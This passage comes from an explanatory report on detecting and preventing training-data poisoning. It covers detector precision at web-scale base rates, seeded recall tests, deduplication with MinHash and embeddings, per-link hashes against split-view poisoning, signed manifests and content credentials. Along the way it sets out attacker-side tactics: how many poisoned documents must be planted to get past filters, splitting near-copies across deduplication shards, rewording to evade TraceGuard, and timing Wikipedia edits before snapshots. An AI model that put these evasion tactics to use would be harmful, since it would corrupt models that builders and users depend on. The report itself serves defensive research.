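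Their detector searches for a change to the input that makes the suspect model choose a particular class but doesn't fool a repaired copy. They scored detectability as the chance that the detector ranks a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for a simple attack that stamps a small patch on pictures.

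| Training set | Poisoned images | Attack success | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, 1.2 million images | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

With five poisoned images, the CIFAR-10 attack was hard to detect and worked fairly well. But backdoors planted with few images were also easier to remove. Repairing a CIFAR-10 model poisoned with 10 images reduced its accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with almost two for a model poisoned with 2,000. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data-poisoning attack that was both robust and undetectable. They found that an attacker who controlled the training process could come much closer, but that attacker has far more power than one who can only plant data.

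These results concern whether a defender can recognise a poisoned *model*, which might be possible without finding the images responsible. The best evidence on detecting individual poisoned items comes from attacks that Li and colleagues adapted to evade TraceGuard. Changing both the pictures and the wording in one attack cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success against an undefended model from 87% to 8%.

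Hiding an attack often weakens it, but a defender can't count on that. Another attack became much harder to detect with no sign of a large loss in strength. Spreading its target text over two different wordings cut the defence's recall from 100% to 12.7%. Without a defence, the reworded attack succeeded 34% of the time on average, compared with 26% for the original, though its success varied so much between training runs that the apparent improvement may be chance. After filtering, the reworded attack still worked 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original.

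### The same detector in two collections

Suppose a detector had 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, much better than any of these, and worked equally well on figures in papers and on web documents. In the 2016 image survey, 782 of 20,621 papers had problems. The detector would flag about 774 of them, along with about 20 papers without problems. In a billion web documents of which 250 are poisoned, it would flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones.

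| | Papers with duplicated images | Poisoned web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3.8% | 0.000025% |
| Bad items flagged | 774 of 782 | 248 of 250 |
| Good items flagged | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Precision | 97.5% | 0.025% |

An editor could reasonably treat nearly every flagged paper as having a real problem, but someone checking flagged web documents would look at about 4,000 clean ones for each poisoned one.

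Running several detectors in a row could help. If a second one had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the million false alarms to about 1,000 and keep 245 of the poisoned documents, for a precision of about 20%. A third such detector would leave about one false alarm. But real detectors often use similar embeddings and similar definitions of normal data, so if one wrongly flags an unusual but harmless document, the next probably will too.

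A builder who simply removed every flagged document would lose 0.1% of the data and leave two or three poisoned documents. For this purpose, recall matters most. An attacker who needs $n$ documents to survive a detector with recall $r$ must get about

$$\frac{n}{1-r}$$

past the earlier stages of curation. With 99% recall, an attacker who needs 250 survivors has to plant 25,000. With the 38.8% recall of the best filter in the crowdsourcing test, about 410 would be enough.

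Precision also matters when a builder wants to know whether anyone has attacked the dataset, because a million unchecked alarms don't establish that. This is one reason poisoning has no base rate comparable to those from the image surveys, where the editors and specialists who confirmed duplications had at most a few hundred cases to check.

### What heavily poisoned tests hide

Researchers often test detectors on datasets with far more poison than anyone expects to find on the web. Gupta and Passerone built a detector for image datasets that converts each picture into an embedding and passes it to a simple classifier. They trained and tested the classifiers on 500 normal and 500 poisoned pictures, divided in different ways, and the best version made no errors on the held-out pictures. They also tested the detector on three larger collections, the largest with 140,000 pictures. Half of the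 pictures in each collection were poisoned.

With so many poisoned pictures, false alarms hardly affect precision. The table shows the precision of the hypothetical detector and of one with TraceGuard's average recall and false positive rate. It assumes that those rates stay the same at every level of poisoning.

| Share of items poisoned | 99% recall, 0.1% false positives | 98.4% recall, 5.4% false positives |
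|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| 3.8% | 97.5% | 42% |
| 0.3% | 75% | 5% |
| 250 in a billion | 0.025% | 0.0005% |

When half the test data is poisoned, the two detectors look similar, although one wrongly flags clean items 54 times as often as the other. Accuracy and F1 scores from such a test are therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform on web data.

Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 70,000 clean pictures, its false positive rate could still be as high as one in 23,000, by the same $3/n$ bound as for random samples. At that rate, it would raise about 43,000 false alarms on a billion pictures.

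Gupta and Passerone also made their poisoned pictures with a technique that makes a trained classifier misidentify them, and trained the detector on pictures altered in the same way. The detector did worse on pictures altered with a technique that makes smaller changes. The altered pictures cut a trained classifier's accuracy to 8%, but misleading a trained model is different from corrupting one during training. The detector can recognise a familiar kind of alteration, which could be useful, but the results do not show that it would find a stealthy backdoor.

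Recall can also change with the amount of poison, because methods such as spectral signatures and TraceGuard look for patterns that the poisoned items create together. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for one attack, TraceGuard missed all of the poison at each of the four rates they tried between zero and 5%, while still removing 10% of the data. In their main test of the same attack, however, TraceGuard found every poisoned item, even though its removal figures imply that only about 0.3% of the items were poisoned. The rate alone can't explain the difference, so the choice of items in the dataset probably matters a great deal. Recall for that attack also depended on the choice of image and text models, and was 100% with one pair and 1% with another.

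Running a defence on a dataset with no poison is the most useful check on false alarms, but few studies do it. When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on clean datasets, it removed 5% to 10% of the items in single-source datasets and 20% of those in a mixture of several sources. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the items from one source but 6% of those from another. A model builder who relied on it could lose much of a legitimate source without having been attacked. The researchers say that removal should not be taken as proof that a contributor acted maliciously.

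Web datasets are also thousands of times larger than the ones in these tests. Li and colleagues found that the running time of TraceGuard's initial steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of items, up to about 600,000. That is encouraging for computing time, but it is little guide to error rates in a collection of billions, which contains many more kinds of unusual but harmless material.

### Planting harmless test items

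A builder could measure recall on a full-sized dataset by planting test items in it. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. The staff don't know which pictures are tests, so the share of test images they catch is a fair measure of how well they detect that kind of threat.

A team could test the filters for a training dataset by writing 300 documents that resemble poison but would teach a model nothing dangerous, such as texts that link an invented word to a harmless phrase. The team would add them at the start of curation, keep a private list of them, and not tell the people who run the filters. After filtering, it would count how many of the 300 the filters had removed and take out the rest before training. Graf and colleagues tested ordinary filters in much the same way with their planted comments.

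If the detector flags 240 of the 300 test items, its measured recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 84%. The builder knows exactly how many test items there were, whereas capture-recapture infers recall from the overlap between two searches. The builder also needs the false positive rate, because a filter that removes nearly everything will remove nearly all the test items too.

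The result can help to estimate how much real poison there is. Suppose people check all the detector's other alarms and confirm 12 poisoned documents. With 80% recall, the estimated total is 12 / 0.8 = 15. If they confirm none, the chance that the detector missed all of $N$ real poisoned documents is

$$(1 - 0.8)^N$$

For $N = 2$ this is 4%. In principle, a clean result would be strong evidence against the presence of even two poisoned documents of the kind tested. A false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about a million false alarms in a billion documents, and checking them by hand at ten seconds each would take roughly 2,800 hours. Checking a random sample of 12 million documents by hand would take 12 times as long, and finding no poison would only rule out 250 or more poisoned documents in the full set.

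That calculation assumes that the detector misses each document independently. Documents from a single attack usually resemble one another, so a detector may catch all of them or none. The 80% might then be closer to the chance of noticing an attack, which would leave about a 20% chance of missing it, however many documents it contained. The team should therefore plant several groups of test items, each written differently and about as large as a plausible attack. Group size matters because some detectors can find poison only when there is enough of it to form a pattern. The people who check alarms also make mistakes, so the team should leave the flagged test items among the documents those people review.

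A seeded test measures recall only for the kinds of poison that its designers thought to imitate. A team that planted only strings of random characters would have measured almost 99% recall for the rewriting step that Graf and colleagues tested, even though that step let through most of the false claims about companies' products.

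## Can searching for duplicates find poison?

Dataset builders already search billions of documents for duplicates, so it would be useful if the same search also found poison. In research papers, duplicate images are good evidence of error or fraud because independent experiments should not produce identical images. When the same image is presented as the result of two different experiments, at least one caption is almost certainly wrong.

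Most copies on the web don't contradict anything. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on data mining, mentions mirrors, copies of a website that differ mainly in details about their host computers. Press releases, software licences and memes also spread by copying. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2025) shows two investment articles that open with the same paragraph about profit margins, except for the company's name.

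Crawlers also add copies. When Ettinger and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the Olmo web pool, 24% of the documents were copies of others in the same crawl archive. Comparing the archives with one another removed another 43%, probably in large part because crawlers had revisited unchanged pages.

The normal amount of duplication also varies between collections. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes data and models for Armenian, reports that the same deduplication recipe removed 22.4% of the documents in an Armenian collection and 0.9% of those in a Russian collection from the same crawler. The researchers attribute the difference to the Armenian news ecosystem. Treating a high duplicate rate as a sign of poisoning would therefore have flagged many ordinary news articles.

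### Exact copies and lookalikes

Matching cryptographic hashes is practical for billions of items, but a copy with one extra comma won't match. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines 13,197 messages that people had sent to chatbots. Exact matching identified 5.81% of them as duplicates, while a method that tolerates small differences identified 31.32%.

For images, a perceptual hash provides some of that tolerance. One simple version shrinks a picture to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then records whether each pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour. That gives 64 yes-or-no answers. Resizing a picture or saving it as a JPEG changes few of them, so a program treats pictures with nearly the same answers as copies. Cropping or rotating the picture can change many answers. Different pictures can also get similar hashes if their light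 and dark areas have the same layout, which would be a serious problem with blots.

### Similar texts among a billion

A program could find similar documents by comparing every pair, but $N$ documents make $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. A billion documents make about 500 quadrillion pairs, which would take a computer roughly 16,000 years to check at a million pairs a second. Son and colleagues considered a full comparison impractical above 30 million documents.

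The usual solution combines two techniques, MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing.

1. **Cut each text into overlapping runs of words**, called shingles. With three-word shingles, "the cat sat on the mat" gives "the cat sat", "cat sat on", "sat on the" and "on the mat".
2. **Define similarity** as the number of shingles two texts share, divided by the number of different shingles in both together. This is the Jaccard similarity, $s$. Changing "mat" to "rug" leaves three shared shingles out of five, so $s = 0.6$.
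3. **Compute a signature.** The program turns every shingle into a number with a hash function and keeps only the smallest number for each text. Any of the shingles in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the two minimums agree with probability $s$. Repeating this with 100 different functions gives each text a signature of 100 numbers.
4. **Sort the signatures into buckets.** The program divides each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers. Two texts share a bucket if they agree on every number in at least one band, and only texts that share a bucket count as possible duplicates.

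One band agrees with probability $s^r$, and all $b$ bands fail to agree with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. The chance that the program considers a pair is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

With 20 bands of five numbers, the chance that two texts match in at least one band is about 0.05 if their similarity is 0.3, 0.47 if it is 0.5, and above 0.999 if it is 0.8. The table compares these settings with those of *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web dataset, and those that Ettinger and colleagues used.

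| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 | *FineWeb2*: 14 bands of 8 | Olmo: 26 bands of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | above 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Longer bands avoid useless comparisons but miss more pairs. Leskovec's Stanford course slides (2025) list such misses as the method's main disadvantage. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, uses only eight bands of eight values and calculates that this would compare 77% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8.

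Many builders then check the pairs that share a bucket. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the check counts how many words or word fragments someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Beam's builders say they accept some false matches in return for speed and recall.

Finally, the program joins matching pairs into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have less in common. Ettinger and colleagues therefore recalculated similarities within each cluster before deleting anything.

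### Comparing embeddings

MinHash depends on shared wording, so it misses paraphrases. SemDeDup, a method from 2023, compares embeddings instead, much as Cicconet and colleagues did with scientific images. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), SemDeDup computes an embedding for each item, clusters the embeddings with k-means, and compares items only within a cluster. It treats two items as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a chosen threshold.

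If a billion items fell evenly into 100,000 clusters, each cluster would contain 10,000 items and about 50 million pairs. That makes 5 trillion comparisons in all, a hundred-thousandth of the full number. The program misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

Embeddings can match copies of a picture even after quite large changes. *DataComp* (2023), a collection of image-text pairs, used them to find web images that also appeared in its test sets. The search matched copies with overlays, different colours or different proportions, and flagged about 2.8% of the images. *IronViT* (2026), an image model, added a SemDeDup-style step because perceptual matching left too much redundancy.

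This tolerance can produce false matches, because two people can write similar things without copying. In *ManufactuBERT* (2025), MinHash followed by SemDeDup removed about 80% of a set of web documents about manufacturing. Some of the removed pages were probably written independently about the same kinds of product.

### How much copying there is

*On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster et al., 2023) used compressed embeddings to search two billion captioned images for duplicates. It found roughly 700 million, with an estimated precision of 91%, so some 60 million of those may not be duplicates. For video, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (Nvidia, 2025) reports that a similar method removed about 30% of the training data for Nvidia's Cosmos models.

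| Collection | Items searched | Method | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo web pool | 38.7 billion documents | Exact hash | 67% |
| Olmo web pool, without exact copies | 12.7 billion documents | MinHash | 24% |
| Armenian web text | 5.8 million documents | MinHash | 22.4% |
| RealNews, a set of news articles | 30 million documents | MinHash | 18% |
| C4, a filtered web dataset | 365 million documents | MinHash | 7.5% |
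| Polish texts from before 1918 | 298,102 documents | MinHash | 0.14% |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion images | Embeddings | About a third |
| Cosmos | Training videos | Embeddings | About 30% |

These rates are not strictly comparable, because the builders used different thresholds and filtered some collections more heavily beforehand. But nearly all are far above any plausible rate of poisoning. If the roughly 3 billion documents that MinHash removed from the Olmo pool included 250 poisoned ones, only about one in 12 million of the removed documents would be poisoned.

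Computing time is no longer the main obstacle. Son and colleagues searched a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2.9 hours on 32 graphics processors of a 2017 model. Webster and colleagues' search took several days but needed only one machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. Developers also don't have to repeat the whole search whenever their dataset grows. *FOLD* (2026) describes a system that checks new documents against those already admitted, with a recall of 94% to 97% on collections of 30 million documents.

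The fast methods are also fairly accurate. On a sample of one million news articles, Son and colleagues found 97% of the duplicates that comparing every pair found.

### Which poison has copies to find?

Deduplication works best on poison that an attacker has repeated exactly. If someone plants the same document 250 times, removing duplicates by exact hash leaves one copy. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) reports a test of this defence on a store of images and texts that a model consults while answering, not on training data. One attack used several identical pictures for each question. Removing duplicates by hash left one picture per question and made the attack much less effective. Another attack used separately generated pictures, and the same defence made no difference.

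Near-copies can survive deduplication when builders split a dataset and search each part separately. Ettinger and colleagues split their documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each one. If 250 near-identical documents fell into those parts at random, each part would receive about eight and keep one, so 32 would survive. Repeating high-scoring text up to seven times could then bring the total back up to 224.

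Whether templated texts match depends on how much varies between them. If a 100-word text is cut into five-word shingles, changing one word in the middle alters five of its 96 shingles. The two versions then have a similarity of 0.90, and MinHash would almost certainly find the pair. Changing four widely separated words lowers the similarity to 0.66, well below the 0.8 that Ettinger and colleagues aimed for.

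A language model can still learn from such copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with copyright traps, distinctive passages that authors hide in their work to find out whether a model has trained on it. The researchers scored how well they could tell which passages a model had seen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 when the copies were identical and 0.87 when each copy had four tokens replaced. Copies that are too different for MinHash to match may therefore still reinforce one another.

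Short passages shared by otherwise different pages are even harder to find. Suppose two unrelated 500-word pages carry the same 38-word comment, about the length that Graf and colleagues used. The pages would share 34 of 958 shingles, a similarity of 0.035. Even with 20 bands of five, MinHash would select the pair for comparison only about one time in a million. The backdoor documents that Souly and colleagues used would be similarly hard to match if each began with different text and ended in different gibberish.

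This fits what Graf and colleagues found. Document-level deduplication, one of their filters, did not affect how many pages with planted comments survived. Their test probably understates how many pages deduplication would remove from a full crawl, since a small sample lacks most of a page's older copies and mirrors. But removing those copies might not help. Suppose an old 500-word page gains a 38-word comment and a crawler saves it again. The two versions have a similarity of about 0.93, so MinHash would match them. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled version in each cluster, which here would be the one with the comment.

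Builders can also look for repeated passages inside documents. Ettinger and colleagues searched for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, but a 38-word English passage is only about half that long. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that splits documents into segments and groups the repeated ones, which could catch shorter passages. Partial overlap is common even in small collections. After the builders of *Wieszcz-XIX* removed near-duplicates, about 6% of the documents they sampled for testing were still at least half contained in the training data.

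Reworded claims share few shingles of any length. Graf and colleagues point out that language models make it feasible to mass-produce planted text without duplicates. Embeddings might group 250 differently worded claims that one car maker is better than another, but the group would also include honest reviews that express the same opinion. A search for duplicates also can't find a single planted item that has no counterpart.

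### What investigators would keep

Even when a search finds copies of poison, most builders delete them without examining them. Ettinger and colleagues gave every cluster an identifier, but they used it to choose which document to keep. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* keeps the document with the higher rank for source and quality. Both approaches make sense for training a model, but an investigator would want to see the whole cluster.

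Some builders keep part of this record. The *FineWeb2* pipeline stores the size of each document's cluster, and *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which covers European Portuguese, comes with software that can keep every duplicate and label its cluster. The record can be small. Eight-byte cluster numbers for all 12.7 billion documents in the Olmo search would take up about 100 gigabytes, compared with 36.5 terabytes for the final text.

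But builders mainly use cluster sizes to decide what to repeat. *Fine PT-PT Web* gives more weight to documents from larger clusters, because frequent copying can be a sign of quality. It caps the weight of very large clusters, which usually contain spam or standard page text. If an attacker planted a moderate number of near-copies, the one that survives deduplication could therefore count for more in training.

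Researchers have already used records of duplication to find training images that a model copied. An earlier team had generated nearly 175 million pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion and found 94 that copied training images. Webster and colleagues instead took 100 of the most duplicated images in LAION-2B and generated nine pictures from each one's caption. Among these 900 pictures, they found several new copies. For one caption about Sylvester Stallone, the model produced the same picture every time.

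For detecting poison, it is more useful to check whether the copies in a cluster have conflicting labels. *Déjà Vu* (2018) describes a search of ImageNet-22k, a large collection of labelled pictures, in which the biggest clusters were error messages from photo sites. The biggest cluster of real pictures was one flower filed under 72 different categories. A single flower can't belong to dozens of species, so some of the labels must be wrong, as when a paper prints the same image with conflicting captions. The conflict here seems to have come from bad labelling and disagreement about the species.

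The opposite pattern, in which many different items share one odd label, can also be a sign of poisoning. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an example in the CC3M dataset. They trained a model on the dataset's pictures and captions, then compared each picture with a random batch of others. A rare group of similar pictures stands out because a batch of about 1,000 usually contains few or no others from the group. The comparison took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, though training such a model takes about 100 processor-hours.

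When Huang and colleagues checked the highest-ranked pictures by hand, they noticed similar images of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. The dataset contained 798 of these images (about 0.03% of the total), all with the same caption. They suspected that models had learned the cake as an accidental backdoor, so they searched for a pattern that would trigger it. The patterns they recovered worked on 92% of test images for their own model and 99% for a public model trained on a related dataset. Such searches can also find patterns that fool a model with no backdoor, so the success rates alone do not prove that the cake pictures were the cause. Counting identical captions might have found the same group without training a model, along with many harmless stock phrases.

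In text, the equivalent would be an unusual claim or phrase that recurs on pages with nothing else in common. Builders would have to search for repeated passages to find it, because the whole pages would never form a cluster. Before deleting older copies of a page, builders could also compare them with the current one to see when a comment appeared. Graf and colleagues suggest a similar check between crawls.

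Cluster membership matters more for finding poison than for deleting duplicates. In a test described in *From Zero to Hero*, two programs agreed on 99.2% of documents, but one reproduced only 71.9% of the other's clusters exactly. The programs are nearly interchangeable for a builder who wants fewer copies, but an investigator who relied on either one could miss related documents in a group.

Somebody also has to decide which clusters to inspect. The Polish collection had 411 clusters, few enough for one person to read. The Olmo pool would have about 30 million, even if MinHash had removed an average of 100 documents from each. A builder would have to rank them, perhaps starting with clusters that have contradictory labels. The flower and cake examples suggest that many of the top-ranked cases would be accidents.

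## Can records of origin show that data have not been tampered with?

Finding a duplicate does not show which copy came first or how the duplicate got there. In an image inquiry, the strongest next step is to ask the authors for the original files. Datasets have no single equivalent to those files, but several kinds of record provide some of the same evidence.

### What the original files can settle

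*Image Integrity in Research Publication* (Christopher, 2020) advises journals to state that they accept only uncropped, unprocessed images, including the weight markers, as raw data. The full membrane shows whether a band lies at the right weight and whether two lanes were neighbours. The untouched pixels show whether someone later erased a band or pasted one in. The file may also record when the image was captured, which helps an examiner check whether two similar panels came from separate experiments. This time is weaker evidence than the image, because instrument clocks can be wrong and people can edit a file's date.

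Records of origin don't reveal mistakes or deception that occurred before the image was taken. If a researcher loads sample B into the gel lane meant for sample A, the raw image is authentic but the caption is false. An investigator would need the notebooks or the remaining samples to detect the swap, and the person under suspicion may have labelled both.

According to the Council of Science Editors' *3.4 Digital Images and Misconduct*, an editor should obtain the original data if there is any possibility of fraud. A corrected figure is enough when the problem has a clear remedy, such as adding a line where an author has spliced a gel.

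The original data are often missing. The Embassy of Good Science's *Potential figure manipulation with corresponding author uncontactable* describes a paper whose corresponding author had retired. The university had dismantled the laboratory, and no co-author knew how the figure was made or where the raw image was. Christopher quotes a reply in which an author reported that the three main researchers had just died in a plane crash, that the computers holding the data were lost with them, and offered to repeat the tests. Christopher's rule is that replacement images are no substitute for missing raw data. A repeated experiment might show that the effect is real, but it would not show that the published image was authentic.

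An editor can at least ask a laboratory for its data, because laboratories are supposed to keep them. Website owners have no such duty, so if a dataset's maintainers want to know later what a link originally led to, they have to record it when they first list the link.

### A hash for every link

The simplest record is a cryptographic hash of each picture. The maintainers download a picture $x$, compute its hash $H(x)$ and publish that beside the link. Anyone who later downloads a picture $x'$ from the link keeps it only if

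$$H(x') = H(x)$$

The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte code. Hashes for five billion pictures would take up 160 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the pictures themselves.

Suppose a dataset's maintainers list the web address of a dog photograph in March and store the photograph's hash, which begins 7c41. In June the site's owner stops paying for the domain, and a stranger buys it and puts a different picture at the same address. A researcher who downloads the dataset in September receives the new picture, whose hash begins e09b. The download program drops it because the hashes don't match, without having to judge whether the picture looks suspicious.

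The same check gives worse results if the history is slightly different.

| What happened to the picture | Does the hash match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | The program keeps a good picture |
| A new owner replaced it after the maintainers hashed it | No | The program drops the poison |
| The original owner resized it after the maintainers hashed it | No | The program drops a good picture |
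| Someone replaced it before the maintainers hashed it | Yes | The program keeps the poison |

The problem in the last row is a real concern for older datasets. Nearly half of the pictures in LAION-400M had changed by August 2022, and the dataset now comes with hashes. If someone computed those hashes from pictures downloaded after the original collection, they match whatever was at each address at that time, including any pictures that had already changed.

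Hashing each picture when a dataset is built blocks split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes what a listed link leads to, but not all datasets include these hashes. A warning from Carlini and colleagues led six datasets to add them, but three others released in 2023, after the researchers published their findings, had none. One version of LAION-5B hashed only the link and caption text, which stay the same when the picture changes.

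People also have to check the hashes. Two older collections of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection could verify them. The researchers have since added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

### How much usable data the check discards

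The loss has been measured only once, and it was large. Carlini and colleagues had the pictures from the first download of CC3M in 2018, and they downloaded the same links again in 2023.

| CC3M pictures | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

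Dead links removed 0.4 million pictures, and the hash check would have removed another 1.8 million. Together, that is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the remaining pictures every year. Almost all of the changes were probably harmless, since the search of CC3M for hijacked domains found only a domain squatter's advertisements. The hash check catches every picture that someone changed after hashing, but after five years it had a false positive rate of about 62% among the pictures still online.

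A builder with billions of pictures might accept that loss, much as builders of text datasets accept heavy filtering. It would be harder to accept for a small collection, or for a study that needs exactly the same data as an earlier one. The losses may also be uneven across websites, because a website that starts compressing its pictures probably compresses all of them.

Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M provides, would still match many of the resized and re-saved pictures. But because these hashes tolerate small changes, an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

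### Keeping a copy

Builders could avoid the loss by distributing saved copies of the pictures instead of links. Every user would then get the same files, and nobody could change them by buying a domain. Maintainers publish links mainly because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

Public archives fill only part of the gap. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes a search of the Internet Archive for one million image links from CommonPool, the large pool of web images behind DataComp. The archive had a date for only 22.7% of them, and the earliest date shows only that the address existed by then. An investigator would have to open the archived copy to check whether it shows the same picture.

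Web text is better protected, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. A builder who uses the October 2026 archive gets the text that Common Crawl saved in October, even if the site has changed hands since. But the archive also preserves anything an attacker planted before the crawl, and an attacker can exploit this by editing a Wikipedia page just before it is saved.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots. One is to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a page will be copied. English Wikipedia's editors take about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If copying took 24 hours, a bad edit would be live for about a tenth of that time, so random ordering would protect roughly 90% of articles. This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit.

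The other is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Of the bad edits that editors eventually reverse, they undo about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. A one-day delay would therefore cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth. It would help less on pages that few people watch, or against edits that look reasonable. Most web pages have no editors to remove a planted comment, so waiting a day before archiving them would achieve little.

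### Signing the list

A hash protects a file only if the hash itself is genuine. Someone who breaks into a server and replaces a file can usually replace the hash listed next to it as well.

Maintainers can make tampering detectable with a signed manifest. They list every file and its hash, then sign the list with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact list. If an intruder changes a file, its hash no longer matches the list. If the intruder changes the list too, the signature check fails.

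Some datasets use a hash as their address, which has a similar effect. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a set of photographs for training software to find dog waste, is available through networks that locate files by their hashes. Any change to the files changes the address, so a paper that cites the address identifies one exact version. Without a signature, though, the reader still has to get the address from a trustworthy source.

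Both methods block tampering with stored copies, but neither protects against a dishonest maintainer, who could sign a poisoned list or give different lists to different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of what maintainers have released, like the logs that browsers use to check website certificates. Users could then confirm that they had all received the same list. Signatures are routine for software packages, but nobody seems to have counted how many public training datasets have them.

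### Machine-readable dataset records

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, developed Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets. A Croissant record lists a dataset's creators, licence and files in a form that programs can read. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, can also record the source data for each file or item, the processing steps that followed, and the people or programs that carried them out.

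Croissant records are widely used. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have them and that Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1 of the format. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires the records for new datasets and since 2026 has also required fields about how the data were collected and processed.

However, many of these records would not help detect tampering. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) strongly recommends a hash for every file in a versioned dataset but does not require one. It advises against hashes for files that are still being updated, since every update would cause an error. Hugging Face, the largest host of public datasets, creates Croissant records automatically, but in the example record in its *Get Croissant metadata*, the hash field contains a link to a GitHub discussion.

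*Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes uploading seven datasets to Hugging Face and to Kaggle, another hosting site. The records that the sites generated automatically contained placeholder links or a single hash for a whole archive instead of one for each file. Computing time does not explain the missing hashes, because the researchers' own program, which hashes every file, processed 9.92 gigabytes of hospital records in 13.3 seconds on a laptop.

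Even a complete Croissant record may not reveal tampering. If a dataset is a list of image links, the file's hash covers only the list, so the pictures behind the links can change undetected unless the list also contains a hash for each one. The history in the record is also only as reliable as the person who wrote it, because the format cannot check whether a processing step happened.

Licence and source audits check some of those claims. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their creators and sources. It found that more than 70% of licences were missing on popular hosting sites and that more than half of those given were wrong. A later audit covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. These audits don't compare files, so they would not detect or block poisoning by any route. But if someone found poison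 in one source, a record of which datasets used it would show where else to look.

### Content credentials

Content credentials can start when someone creates an item, whereas hashes and manifests usually start when a builder collects it. The standard for these credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, software companies and news organisations. According to Adobe Research, the credentials can record which device or program made a picture, how someone edited it and whether generative AI was involved. A program signs this record together with a hash of the picture, so if the picture later changes, it no longer matches the hash.

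If cameras attached signed credentials to the pictures they took, a dataset's maintainers could detect later changes to those pictures, even changes made before the maintainers first saw them. A laboratory camera that did the same for Western blots could give investigators an original whose capture time and pixels were much harder to fake. But an attacker can remove the credentials altogether, and their absence would be suspicious only if most untampered pictures had them.

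At present, hardly any photos published online carry content credentials. PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) reported that in February 2025 the network company Cloudflare gave all its customers a setting that preserves credentials when its servers process pictures. Four months later, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) complained that almost no photos published online had them. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which exists to promote credentials, is more hopeful and describes people starting to rely on them.

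The best count comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news organisations. Each month it collects the main picture from up to 20 recent articles at each publisher. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that in November 2026 about 40 of 7,350 pictures from 477 publishers (0.54%) had credentials. That share was more than double July's, but a builder who accepted only signed pictures would still have discarded over 99% of the sample.

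IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists 15 signed pictures among the 6,845 in July's smaller set. Thirteen had valid credentials, one had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI, which attaches credentials to pictures its models generate, had signed six of the 15, and four came from IPTC's own website.

The numbers are low partly because publishers' programs for shrinking pictures for the web often delete all the embedded metadata. In September 2026, IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) found no embedded metadata in 89.3% of news pictures. IPTC usually could not tell whether a publisher had removed the metadata or never added any.

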